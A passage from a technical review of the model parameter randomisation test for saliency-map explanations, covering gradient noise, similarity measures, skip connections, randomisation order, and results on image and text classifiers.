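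The cause is that each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network on which every unit is on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When the weights are random, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs correlate only through the paths that are on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the units in a layer, and that a quarter of the units are on for both inputs. Half of the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, and the shared portion of the paths halves with every layer. After $L$ layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

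$$\left(\frac{1/4}{1/2}\right)^L = \frac{1}{2^L} .$$

Ten layers bring it down to about 0.001.

The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which have skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. In these networks it falls as $(3/4)^L$, which is 0.056 after ten layers. It falls much more slowly still, roughly as $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, if the network also uses batch normalisation and multiplies each layer's added contribution by a factor $\beta$. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples. For a residual network of 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a typical correlation of 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$. They also tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The structure shared by the gradients for different images quickly disappeared with depth in plain networks,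 but was still visible at 50 layers in residual networks.

Because of shattering, a change in brightness too small to see could switch enough units on or off to produce a very different saliency map. Binder and colleagues argue that this noise is why gradient methods do so well on MPRT, and that it carries over to gradient times input and, to a lesser degree, to integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which average many gradients. Their experiments fit this account. They randomised three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) from the output down and averaged the results over 1,000 images. The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients all had lower SSIM than guided backpropagation, although guided backpropagation did better in occlusion tests.

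The argument linking shattering to MPRT scores has two gaps. Balduzzi and colleagues did their calculations for random networks and expect shattering to decrease during training, so their results apply more directly to the randomised network in MPRT than to the trained one. They also compare gradients at different inputs, whereas MPRT compares maps of the same input from two networks. Hedström and colleagues provide better evidence that noise lowered the gradient methods' scores. They found that SSIM rose strongly for these methods when Smooth MPRT averaged their maps over noisy copies of the input.

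What counts as noise is also disputed. A gradient is the exact slope of the class score at one point, so if it varies erratically, the network's function is jagged. That is no problem for someone who wants to know the slope at that point, for example to find the smallest change that would alter the prediction. Binder and colleagues object because in deep networks this variation has little to do with the prediction. Their objection is stronger for a user who asks why the network recognised a bird, since an invisible change to the photograph should not alter the answer.

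### Other similarity measures

Rank correlation has the same weakness. It divides the covariance of the two sets of ranks by the product of their standard deviations. If Binder and colleagues' assumption that the covariance is not negative also applies to the ranks, the lowest possible value is zero, which unrelated maps reach. Ranking limits the influence of extreme scores, but noise still shuffles the order of the pixels. If the scores in the earlier example follow a normal distribution, adding as much noise as signal lowers the rank correlation from 0.58 to 0.29, almost exactly as much as it lowers the ordinary correlation.

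(A remark after the proof goes too far. It claims that the covariance of the ranks is non-negative exactly when the covariance of the scores is. The maps $(1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100)$ and $(5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 100)$ have a strongly positive covariance because of their shared extreme value, but their rank correlation is −0.14. The theorem itself does not depend on the remark.)

A higher mean squared error means a larger change. For maps with mean zero and a root mean square of 1, it equals $2 - 2r$. In the example, noise raises the error from 0.8 to 1.4, and pure noise would give 2. Binder and colleagues measured errors close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients, and they suspect that shattering noise is the cause. A complete change in the explanation would also give 2, so the measurement is consistent with their suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

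The 2025 review by Dembinsky and colleagues still lists SSIM and correlation as ways to compare heat maps in MPRT, and allows any other suitable similarity measure. Changing the measure will not help if unrelated maps still get the best score. Efficient MPRT avoids this problem by comparing how complex the two maps are instead of measuring their similarity.

Scores from several layers can help show whether noise caused a low score. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method that masks parts of an input to explain how far apart a model places two inputs, and reports rank correlations from MPRT for four layers. Randomising from the output down gave values between −0.10 and 0.28. The paper interprets these as a sign that the maps depend strongly on the model, but noise could also have produced them. Randomising each layer separately gave 0.11, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.92.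 The value of 0.92 would be very unlikely if the original map were mostly independent noise, so noise in that map probably doesn't explain the low scores. The maps from the other randomised networks could still have been noisier.

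## How much should an explanation change when some layers are randomised?

Noise can lower a similarity score even when the new weights contribute little to the drop. In top-down randomisation, a score can also stay high for a legitimate reason. The lower layers keep their trained weights until the last round, so the network still computes some of what it did before, and a faithful explanation should keep the matching part of its map. Binder and colleagues give three arguments for this, about features without influence, skip connections and strong activations. If they are right, the method whose similarity falls fastest is not necessarily the most faithful.

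### Features without influence

Partway through top-down randomisation, the network consists of an intact lower part $\phi$ and a random upper part $g$ with weights $\theta_R$:

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R) .$$

The upper part, $g$, receives only $\phi(x)$. If changing pixel $x_i$ does not change $\phi(x)$, it cannot affect the output, whatever weights $g$ has. An explanation that gives low scores to features without influence must therefore give this pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues note that integrated gradients, LRP and Shapley values (which average a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features) have this property.

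Binder and colleagues took VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier without skip connections, kept the layers up to layer 12 and randomised the rest, using five random seeds. They then computed LRP maps for three photographs, explaining the classes tench (a fish), golf ball and church. Many structures stayed visible after randomisation, including the outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers holding it, the golf ball and the flagstick. The surface of the lake, the skin and the grass stayed unimportant. They also explained the summed activations of layer 12, which do not depend on the random layers, and the lake and the grass were already weak in those maps.

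The experiment is only an illustration, since it covers three images and one family of methods, and the comparison is visual. The logical argument does not depend on the experiment, but it applies strictly only to pixels with no influence on $\phi$, and real pixels usually have a little influence. A random upper part could amplify that influence, although there is no reason to expect it to favour the lake over the fish.

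Blank regions have a simple effect on SSIM. If a patch is zero in both maps, all its means, variances and covariances are zero, and the index becomes

$$\frac{C_1}{C_1} \times \frac{C_2}{C_2} = 1 .$$

Suppose 40% of the windows are blank in both maps, and the others are unrelated and score 0.01. The average SSIM is then about 0.41. Keeping the signs makes no difference, because the blank windows contain only zeros. A noisy method would do better on the test, since random speckle across the lake would lower the blank windows' scores to 0.01 as well.

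The argument also predicts that, for a faithful method, similarity should decline gradually over many rounds. Just after the classifier becomes random, $\phi$ contains nearly the whole trained network and has already filtered out much of the image. With each further round $\phi$ loses a layer and filters out less, until after full randomisation it is just the input. An area-under-the-curve ranking therefore places a method with this gradual decline below one whose similarity drops suddenly.

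### Skip connections

In a residual network, the skip connection adds a block's input $h$ to the output of its weighted path, $F(h;\theta)$. Leaving out some details of real networks, let $v$ be the classifier's weights for one class. The class score after the last block is

$$v \cdot \big(h + F(h;\theta)\big) = v \cdot h + v \cdot F(h;\theta) .$$

Take $h = (4, 1)$, $F = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $v = (1, -1)$. The skip connection contributes 3 and the weighted path contributes 1, for a score of 4. If new weights in the block change $F$ to $(-0.3, 0.4)$, the skip connection still contributes 3 but the weighted path contributes −0.7, so the score is 2.3.

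Binder and colleagues generalise this by approximating the layers above the random one as linear near the input. The output then splits into two terms,

$$\hat{f}(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x),$$

and only $A$ depends on the new weights. If the explanation method is linear, meaning that its map for a sum of functions is the sum of their maps, the explanation splits in the same way. The map of $B$ must then appear in full both before and after randomisation.

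Their experiment used ResNet-34, a residual network for ImageNet, and the same three photographs. They reset one convolutional layer at a time, in each of the network's four stages, and plotted all 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated. For a layer in the last stage, they also used LRP to split the explanation into the part that passed through the skip connection and the part that passed through the weights. The complete map looked much as before because the skip part barely changed and was stronger than the weighted part, which changed a lot.

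How high the score should be depends on the balance between the two parts. Let the map of $B$ have variance $b$, and let the maps of $A$ before and after randomisation be unrelated to $B$ and to each other, with variance $a$ each. The correlation between the complete maps is then

$$\frac{b}{a+b} .$$

If the skip part has four times the variance of the weighted part, a faithful explanation should score 0.8. A method could reach 0.4 by adding as much noise as signal, or zero by leaving out the skip part. Both changes would count as improvements under the test, although both make the explanation less faithful.

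For single-layer randomisation, this is the strongest of the three arguments, because a map that changes completely needs justifying when the class scores have hardly changed. The argument is weaker for the cascade. Top-down randomisation starts with the classifier, so the skip connections still carry features upwards, but the classifier no longer combines them in the way it learned. In the example, replacing $v$ by $(-0.2, 0.9)$ changes the skip connection's contribution from 3 to 0.1. Binder and colleagues accordingly draw their conclusion about the preserved part for tests that randomise a single layer.

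### Strong activations

The third argument applies to any ReLU network, with or without skip connections. It rests on the observation that a strongly activated unit in the last intact layer tends to contribute more to the next layer than a weakly activated one, even when the weights between the two layers are random.

Theorem 2 in Binder and colleagues makes this precise for one unit in the first random layer. Let $X_L$ be a group of large activations that feed into the unit and $X_S$ a group of small ones. None of them is negative, and every member of $X_L$ is at least $K$ times as large as every member of $X_S$. The new weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let $T_L$ be the large group's contribution, which is the sum of its activations $x_l$ after each is multiplied by its new weight, and let $T_S$ be the same sum for the small activations $x_s$. The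 theorem gives the probability that the small group contributes at least as much as the large group, $0 < T_L \le T_S$, as the upper tail of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails:

$$P(Z \ge K) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}} .$$

In the proof, each of the two sums is a normal variable with mean zero and variance proportional to the sum of the squared activations in its group. The sums are independent, so their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution with scale $\sqrt{\sum x_s^2 / \sum x_l^2}$. This scale is at most $\gamma/K$ because the activations differ by a factor of at least $K$. The small group reaches the large one when the ratio is at least 1. At scale $\gamma/K$, this is as likely as a ratio of at least $K$ at scale $\gamma$. The formula is therefore an upper limit, exact only when all activations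 within each group are equal and the groups differ by exactly $K$.

For groups of equal size, $\gamma = 1$. The tail is about 0.10 for $K = 3$ and 0.03 for $K = 10$.

These values hold only if the large group's sum is positive, a condition that the proof assumes but the theorem's wording obscures. The sum is positive in only half of all draws. In the other half it is negative, and the small group's sum usually exceeds it by being less negative or above zero. Without the condition, the small group's sum is therefore larger half the time, whatever $K$ is. The inequality as printed gives the probability that the large group's sum is positive and the small group's sum is larger still, which is half the tail.

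For explanations, the relevant draws are those that switch the unit on, because most methods pass nothing back through a unit that is off. If the unit has no bias and no other inputs, it is on when the two groups' sums add up to more than zero. Given that the unit is on, the probability that the small group contributes more than the large one is twice the tail probability, because this can also happen when the large group's sum is negative.

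| Event, for groups of equal size | $K = 3$ | $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Small group contributes at least as much, given that the large group's sum is positive | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Large group's sum is positive and the small group contributes at least as much | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| Small group contributes more, given that the unit is on | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The qualitative conclusion still holds, since strong activations dominate in most cases. But at $K = 3$ the exceptions are twice as common as you would expect from the theorem's tail.

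Group size also matters. In a photograph of a distant bird, the weakly activated background may have nine times as many units as the bird. Then $\gamma = 3$, and for $K = 3$ the tail rises to 0.25. But a heat map shows the score of each pixel, so the average contribution within a region may be more relevant than the total. Binder and colleagues show that using averages inverts $\gamma$ to $\sqrt{|X_L|/|X_S|}$, which is 1/3 in this example and gives a tail of only 0.035. The background's total contribution may sometimes match the bird's even though the background looks much fainter.

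To find realistic values of $K$, they recorded the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 for 1,000 ImageNet images. In each layer they compared the top 5, 10 or 15% of activations with the bottom 10 to 50%. Comparing the top 5% with the bottom half gives $\gamma = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, so $K$ has to be about 10 to bring the tail below 0.1. The resulting probabilities were mostly low, and in some ResNet-50 layers almost zero. One reason is that in most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations are exactly zero, and a zero activation contributes nothing whatever the weights are.

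### From activations to maps

The theorem describes the network's forward pass. Binder and colleagues connect it to explanations by showing that if two inputs feed only into the same unit, and both contribute positively, then gradient times input, Shapley values and one family of LRP rules give the input with the larger contribution an absolute score at least as large as the other's. For these methods, strong activations should therefore lead to prominent regions in the explanation map.

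The plain gradient lacks this property. If an active unit has weights $(1, 2)$ and inputs $(3, 1)$, the inputs contribute 3 and 2. Gradient times input ranks them in that order, but the gradient is $(1, 2)$, which reverses the ranking. The theorem therefore sets no minimum similarity for gradient maps. A gradient map may change more than an LRP map because of noise, or because the gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

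Strong activations also preserve the location of important regions better than their sign. When weights are drawn symmetrically around zero, a contribution is as likely to be negative as positive, so the bird may stay prominent but switch from evidence for the class to evidence against it. The explanations before and after randomisation would then look very similar if compared by absolute scores, but might show no similarity if compared by signed scores. Integrated gradients showed this pattern on MNIST.

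In their supplement, Binder and colleagues identify one case where positive scores dominate. If a ReLU network has no positive biases, the class score is positive, and the explanation shares each unit's score among its inputs without giving any to the biases, then the scores in every layer add up to the class score. The map therefore has a positive total, whether the network is trained or random. This makes two maps more similar even when their patterns are unrelated. For example, two maps with unrelated patterns and a root mean square of 1 have a mean squared error of 1.5 if their means are 0.5, compared with 2 if their means are zero. A random classifier gives a fixed class a positive score in only about half of all draws, so the effect will not appear in every comparison.

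These arguments show that a faithful explanation should often score above zero after partial randomisation, but they don't give an expected score for a real network, so they can't be used to judge whether an observed SSIM of 0.4 is about right or far too high. They also don't justify a map that stays identical through every round. Binder and colleagues accept the 2018 premise that a weight change that alters the model's behaviour should also alter the explanation. They would use similarity scores only to test whether randomisation changes the explanations a method produces, not to rank the methods whose explanations change.

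### Top-down and bottom-up order

Randomising from the input upwards removes the learned features first. Binder and colleagues briefly suggested that this order might give different results, because it destroys the strong activations that Theorem 2 starts from. Hedström and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet images. They kept signs where a method's sign has meaning and divided each map by its root mean square.

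In all four combinations of network and order, accuracy fell to about 0.001, chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as one layer was randomised. The similarity scores varied much more across these combinations. In the bottom-up order, SSIM was lower for every explanation method and tended to fall faster, and the gaps between methods were smaller. Guided backpropagation and an LRP variant that uses only positive contributions looked almost insensitive to randomisation in the top-down order, but their explanations changed considerably in the bottom-up order.

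Accuracy collapsed in this experiment but class scores stayed correlated in the ResNet-34 experiment, probably because the two experiments reset different layers. In the ResNet-34 experiment, Binder and colleagues reset a convolutional layer that a skip connection bypasses, and left the classifier intact. A top-down cascade starts with the classifier and a bottom-up cascade starts with the first convolution, and in a standard residual network no skip connection bypasses either layer. A random classifier mixes up the classes at once, and a random first convolution gives every later layer unfamiliar input.

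Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much of the network is left intact. When only the classifier is random, the network predicts the wrong class, but its output still depends on the same features as before, such as the fish rather than the lake. Hedström and colleagues take chance accuracy in both randomisation orders as confirmation that both disrupt the model enough. Chance accuracy shows that the predictions are useless, but not how much a map of influential pixels should change.

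In a second experiment, Hedström and colleagues computed LRP explanations for the output of an intermediate layer as well as for the final output, then reset only the first or only the last layer with weights. They sorted the original scores into 100 bins by absolute value and measured the average change in each bin. Resetting the first layer changed both explanations. Resetting the last layer changed only the explanation of the final output, and by less.

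Part of that result is true by construction, because an explanation of an intermediate layer's output cannot depend on the layers above it. Resetting the last layer therefore could not have changed that explanation. The comparison at the final output is more informative. Resetting the first layer had the greater effect there, which agrees with the claim that top-down randomisation leaves more of the computation in place.

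Hedström and colleagues mention layer order as an influence on how MPRT ranks methods in the main text of their 2024 paper, but in the supplement, changing to bottom-up order moved the rankings only slightly. They suspect that other factors, such as SSIM's sensitivity to noise, still shape the bottom-up results. If so, the new order removes one cause of high scores, but noisy methods keep their advantage. The smaller gaps between methods also make the rankings easier to overturn.

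### What a bottom-up curve can show

Both orders end with every layer random, so they differ only at the points in between. In a top-down curve, those points show how much of the original map remains when the upper layers are random but the lower layers are still trained. In a bottom-up curve, the first point compares the original map with one from a network whose upper layers are receiving random features. Later points show how the explanation of that broken network changes as more layers become random. If similarity reaches its lowest level in the first round, the rest of the curve adds almost no information.

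Bottom-up order can also hide a serious fault. A method could return the activations of the first layer, enlarged to the size of the image, and ignore every layer above. Its map would change in the first bottom-up round, so its curve would look excellent, but the map would be the same for every class and for every network with the same first layer. A top-down cascade would expose this, because the similarity would stay at 1 until the final round. A developer who suspects an error in the classifier needs an explanation that is sensitive to the upper layers.

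Resetting a single layer can test whether an explanation depends on that layer's parameters while leaving the other layers' weights intact. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 and found results that corresponded to those of the cascade. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed almost unchanged whichever layer they reset. This is hard to reconcile with the bottom-up results from 2024, because a bottom-up cascade begins by resetting the first layer alone. But the two studies used different networks and scaled the maps differently, and the 2024 account describes the curves as a whole rather than that first step.

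Hedström and colleagues call for more experiments before researchers rely on bottom-up order. They suggest it may be simpler to skip the intermediate stages and compare the trained network with a fully random one, as Efficient MPRT does. This avoids the choice of order and the effects of intact lower layers, but it doesn't show which layers an explanation depends on.

Binder and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about the intermediate stages. Nobody deploys a network with a random top half, so it is unclear what practical property of a trained network the top-down scores measure. Occlusion tests have a similar weakness, since they use unnatural images and their results depend on how a region is hidden. But they at least use the trained network that somebody wants to understand.

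### Leaving out what randomisation cannot change

A test could exclude the parts of a map that ought to stay the same, instead of changing the order in which layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues propose two ways to do this but do not test them.

One option is to score only the input features the model responds to. The experimenter would explain the activations of the last intact layer and keep the pixels with non-zero scores. In the earlier SSIM example, this would remove the 40% of windows that were blank in both maps and reduce the average from 0.41 to 0.01. Sundararajan and Taly used a simple version of this by excluding black pixels, which left an absolute correlation of about 0.4 on MNIST.

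The remaining 0.4 shows a limit of this approach, which removes pixels that score zero but leaves differences in strength among the others. Pixels in photographs also rarely score exactly zero, so the experimenter would have to choose a cut-off. And the selection relies on an explanation method to find the pixels that matter, although the test is meant to judge such methods. If the selection uses LRP, an error in LRP could remove pixels that another method scored correctly.

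When the randomisation proceeds layer by layer, the last intact layer changes each round, so the set of selected pixels would change too. A fall in similarity between two rounds could then come from the new weights or from the change in pixels. Using one fixed set for the whole curve would avoid this, but the set would be too strict for some rounds or too lenient for others.

The other refinement is to separate the part of the function that randomisation does not change, such as the contribution of a skip connection, and test only the rest. In the ResNet example with an expected correlation of 0.8, a method's map of the weighted path would then have to change. LRP can separate the paths, and so can any method whose maps add up in the same way. For methods without that property, there may be no unique way to divide a finished map into fixed and variable parts.

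The problem extends beyond image classifiers, and in some models even full randomisation does not solve it. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies weight randomisation to a weather model similar to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting system. The model has direct skip connections from input to output, which carry the predicted variable's own values from six hours earlier. In simplified form, the forecast at one location is

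$$y = x_{\text{own}} + F(x;\theta),$$

where $x_{\text{own}}$ is the earlier value at that location. The gradient with respect to that value is $1 + \partial F/\partial x_{\text{own}}$. New weights change the second term, but the 1 remains even if every layer is random. A gradient map may therefore always mark the predicted location, and rightly so, because the model always passes that value on.

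*GNN-VIEW* interprets its results by comparing them with reference control conditions instead of reading the raw scores. It uses 50 randomly chosen prediction targets and the 50 on which the model made its largest errors, and limits how many of the second group can come from one variable. It also includes deletion tests, which check the explanations against the trained model's behaviour.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that both of their proposals are hard to define formally or need a separate solution for each architecture. The proposals would lose much of the generality of the original test, which runs on any network whose weights can be reset.

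### Measuring how far the model changed

A more general remedy is to measure how much randomisation changes the model and check whether the explanation changes accordingly. Suppose three interventions on a network change its output by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that method P changes its maps by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, while a noisy method Q changes them by 0.96, 0.95 and 0.96.

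| Intervention | Change in output | Change in P's maps | Change in Q's maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

MPRT would rank Q above P, because Q's maps change by 0.96 on average and P's by 0.5. But the changes in P's maps correlate perfectly with the changes in output, whereas the changes in Q's maps have zero correlation with them. Comparing changes in the maps with changes in output would account for preserved features and skip connections without having to identify them, because anything that keeps the output stable lowers the change expected in the explanation. It would also penalise noise, since maps that change completely after a mild intervention no longer match the model.

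Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) develop this general approach in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*. Their criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, concerns how well an explanation aligns with its model. It unifies existing perturbation-based tests and needs no pass mark. They tried it on text, images and tabular data, with explainers including local linear approximations, language models that describe another model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activations into simpler features.

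The word "geometric" in the title refers to a problem with measuring change by plain distance. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues argue that current evaluations overlook the learned geometry of models and explanations, and they use tools from differential geometry to account for it. Plain distance can mislead because equal changes in raw scores can affect a prediction very differently. In a two-class classifier, raising the score difference between the classes from 0 to 2 raises the probability of the favoured class from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 8 to 10 changes that probability by less than 0.001.

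Comparing the models' outputs at a single input would not be enough, even with a perfect measure of distance. Suppose the trained model is $f(x) = x_1$, the altered model is $\hat{f}(x) = x_2$, and both are explained at the input $(1, 1)$. Both outputs are 1, so the measured change is zero. But the models depend on different features, and their gradients, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, are orthogonal, as they should be. A test that required the explanation to stay the same would penalise the correct explanation. The comparison therefore has to include how each model's output changes as the input varies.

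## Does the result depend on the task and the model?

Randomising every layer removes any similarity caused by intact layers, but the maps from the trained and randomised networks can still agree for reasons unrelated to the explanation method. If an image contains one object on a plain background, a trained network probably relies on the object. A random network may respond to it too, because little else in the image varies. A faithful method would then highlight the object for both networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises this objection to the 2018 experiments. An MNIST image contains only a digit, and many ImageNet photographs show a single centred object that matches the label.

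### Random networks respond to objects

Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, measured how well untrained networks locate objects. They added up all the grids from a network's last convolutional stage, marked the positions above the average, and compared the resulting box with the true one. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least half of the area the two covered together. They also tested a vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network, and a method that weights each grid by the classifier's weights for one class. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on ImageNet and on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

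| Network and method | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | Birds, trained | Birds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, sum of grids | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| ResNet-50, grids weighted by class | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
| Vision transformer, sum of grids | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| Box around the whole image | 38.8 | 38.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

With the simple sum, the random ResNet-50 kept 72% of the trained network's advantage over a whole-image box on ImageNet, and 88% on the birds. A random Inception v3, the architecture used in the 2018 ImageNet experiments, reached 52.2% on ImageNet, slightly more than the trained ResNet-50, while a random VGG-16 reached only 40.8%. Cao and Wu conjecture that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLU units are more often off there. Replacing the ReLUs in the random ResNet-50 with sigmoid units, which never switch off completely,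 cut its score on the birds from 41.8% to 22.6%.

The second row of the table shows that this bias does not affect every map. Random class weights count some grids positively and others negatively, and on ImageNet the resulting maps did worse than a box around the whole image. GradCAM weights its grids in a similar way, which may help explain why it passed the test in 2018. Cao and Wu did not compute gradient or guided backpropagation maps, so their results make the objection plausible but do not show how much it explains the original failures.

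### Images with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld write the effect of training on the map of an image $x$ as an average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x) .$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 test on MNIST covers only the digit-recognition term of this sum. That term can be close to zero while others are large.

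They call the task a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses. The label does not quite fit, because MPRT compares the two networks on the same image, which already removes the image's influence on the comparison. The task matters because training has a larger effect for some tasks than for others. Differences in opposite directions could also cancel in the sum, so the separate terms are more informative than the total.

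They examined separate terms in their experiments, using tasks where a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random network would. In the first experiment, they erased half the digit in half of the MNIST images and trained a network to detect which images had been changed. For intact digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one.

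In the second experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition, and both reached 99% accuracy. The gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. Both sets of maps also looked different from those of a random network.

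The third experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. Their positions were random, and the correct label was always the class from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on this task to about 77% accuracy. For a pair with an espresso and a baboon, the fine-tuned network's maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of the network before fine-tuning covered both photographs. Both explanation methods therefore pass the test on these tasks.

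The digit and shape networks give the strongest evidence, because they share an architecture and an image, and only their weights can account for the different maps. Guided backpropagation therefore cannot be invariant to the weights in general, since a single clear change refutes that claim. (The evidence on how it responds in ordinary classifiers is more mixed.)

Comparing two trained networks also gives a wider contrast than comparing a trained network with a random one. Suppose two objects each cover 20% of an image, and an ideal map is 1 on the objects a network responds to and 0 elsewhere. If the trained network responds to one object and the random network to both, their maps correlate at 0.61, although neither contains an error. If two trained networks each respond to a different object, their maps correlate at −0.25.

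Using constructed pairs instead of natural images makes it possible to check the maps against a known correct object, but it also makes the test easy. A method that finds the espresso could still draw only the edges inside that photograph. Success on these pairs doesn't guarantee the finer distinctions a developer needs to tell whether a network recognises a bird by its beak or by the branch it sits on. The evidence is also visual, with no similarity scores, so it can't show which of the two methods changes more. Yona and Greenfeld accept that explanations should depend on the model, but conclude that this requirement may be too weak to separate existing methods.

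### Image and text classifiers

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* compares Inception with the BERT sentiment classifier, randomising each from the output down, with ten random draws per layer. It computes integrated gradients with and without the factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$, which the standard form includes. On images, the maps without this factor looked random from the third randomisation step, and their SSIM was almost half that of the standard maps. On text, the median cosine similarity was close to zero for both forms.

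Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain the difference by the way a language model represents its input. Each token, a word or part of a word, enters the network as a long list of numbers called an embedding. To obtain one score per token, the experimenter adds up the attributions over that list:

$$E_{\text{token}} = \sum_d (x_d - \bar{x}_d)\, g_d ,$$

where $g_d$ is the average gradient for entry $d$. When the gradients are effectively random, positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the sign of the total is random too. The sum's typical size depends on the length of the vector $x - \bar{x}$, so unless these lengths differ greatly between tokens, the input gives no word a consistent advantage. In a photograph, by contrast, the factor varies strongly from pixel to pixel and leaves a visible outline.

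They conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation in text than in images, but this depends on the similarity measure, which was SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Their supplement also reports rank correlation for both. On images it fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomised, with or without the input factor, and on text its median was also close to zero. By this measure, the difference between images and text largely disappears.

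Noisier gradients may explain the low similarity in Inception, but they probably don't explain it in BERT. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, the squared difference between the change in output that an explanation implies when the input varies and the actual change. Mean infidelity over ten images rose from 2.8 in the trained Inception network to about 12.7 million at the third step. In BERT it stayed below $10^{-16}$ throughout. However, infidelity also grows with the size of the network's outputs, so noise may not be the only cause of the rise in Inception.

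Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, obtained a very different result on text. They trained four language models on four data sets and took the quarter of tokens that each explanation ranked highest. They measured the overlap between two such sets as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one. For comparison, they trained each classifier twice from different starting weights, and the two versions agreed on 88 to 98% of predictions. The table gives the average overlap in per cent. SHAP, the last method, estimates Shapley values by removing many subsets of tokens.

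| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two random choices of a quarter of the tokens would overlap by about 14%. Gradient explanations from an untrained classifier matched those from the trained one as well as those from a second trained classifier did. Only SHAP clearly distinguished the untrained classifier from the second trained one.

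Two choices help to reconcile this with the near-zero similarity in the BERT experiment. Zafar and colleagues reset only the layers above the language model's encoder, so much of the trained computation survived. This can explain only part of the difference, because cosine similarity in the BERT experiment was already low when only the classifier was random. Zafar and colleagues also took the length of each token's attribution vector, which is never negative, whereas Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed its signed entries. As with MNIST, signed scores changed far more than unsigned ones.

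*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeats the comparison using explanations based on attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different tokens. The overlap between trained and untrained classifiers ranged from 0.12 to 0.28, close to chance at the lower end. The paper's training procedure raised the overlap between the first trained classifier and three others from about 0.34 to 0.44–0.56, but hardly changed the overlap with the untrained classifier.

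The result also depends on whether the explanation scores tokens or sentences. In 10 of 12 cases in *More Than Words* (2021), SHAP explanations of trained and untrained models had a lower median overlap when they scored whole sentences than when they scored single tokens. Integrated gradients gave the opposite pattern. Part of the SHAP result may be due to the small number of sentences in a text. In a text of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two random pairs have no sentence in common 54% of the time, so the median overlap by chance is zero.

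Some text explanations also rely on a second model that randomisation does not change. Input marginalisation scores a word by replacing it with alternatives from a separate language model and measuring the effect on the classifier. *Double Trouble* (2021) reports that when the last layer of BERT-based classifiers was randomised, the average change in the size of these scores was about 1.5 times smaller than for a method that deletes the word. The language model nearly always puts back a predictable word, such as "hot" before "air balloons", so the word gets a low score regardless of how the classifier uses it.

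### The choice of random weights

The results on objects also depended on how the random weights were drawn. Cao and Wu's main experiments used Kaiming initialisation, which sets the spread of each layer's weights to suit ReLU units. With it, the random ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 48.2% on ImageNet. Accuracy was 42.2% with the older Xavier scheme, which assumes linear units, and 50.0% with weights drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. An experimenter who wants a random network that ignores objects could therefore get closer to one by changing only the initialisation.

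Kokhlikyan and colleagues used Xavier weights on Inception and said that the rise in infidelity depends on this choice, but they did not compare schemes. Changing the shape of the weight distribution made no difference to Adebayo and colleagues' findings. Changing its spread may matter more, because the spread determines how strongly signals grow or shrink from layer to layer.

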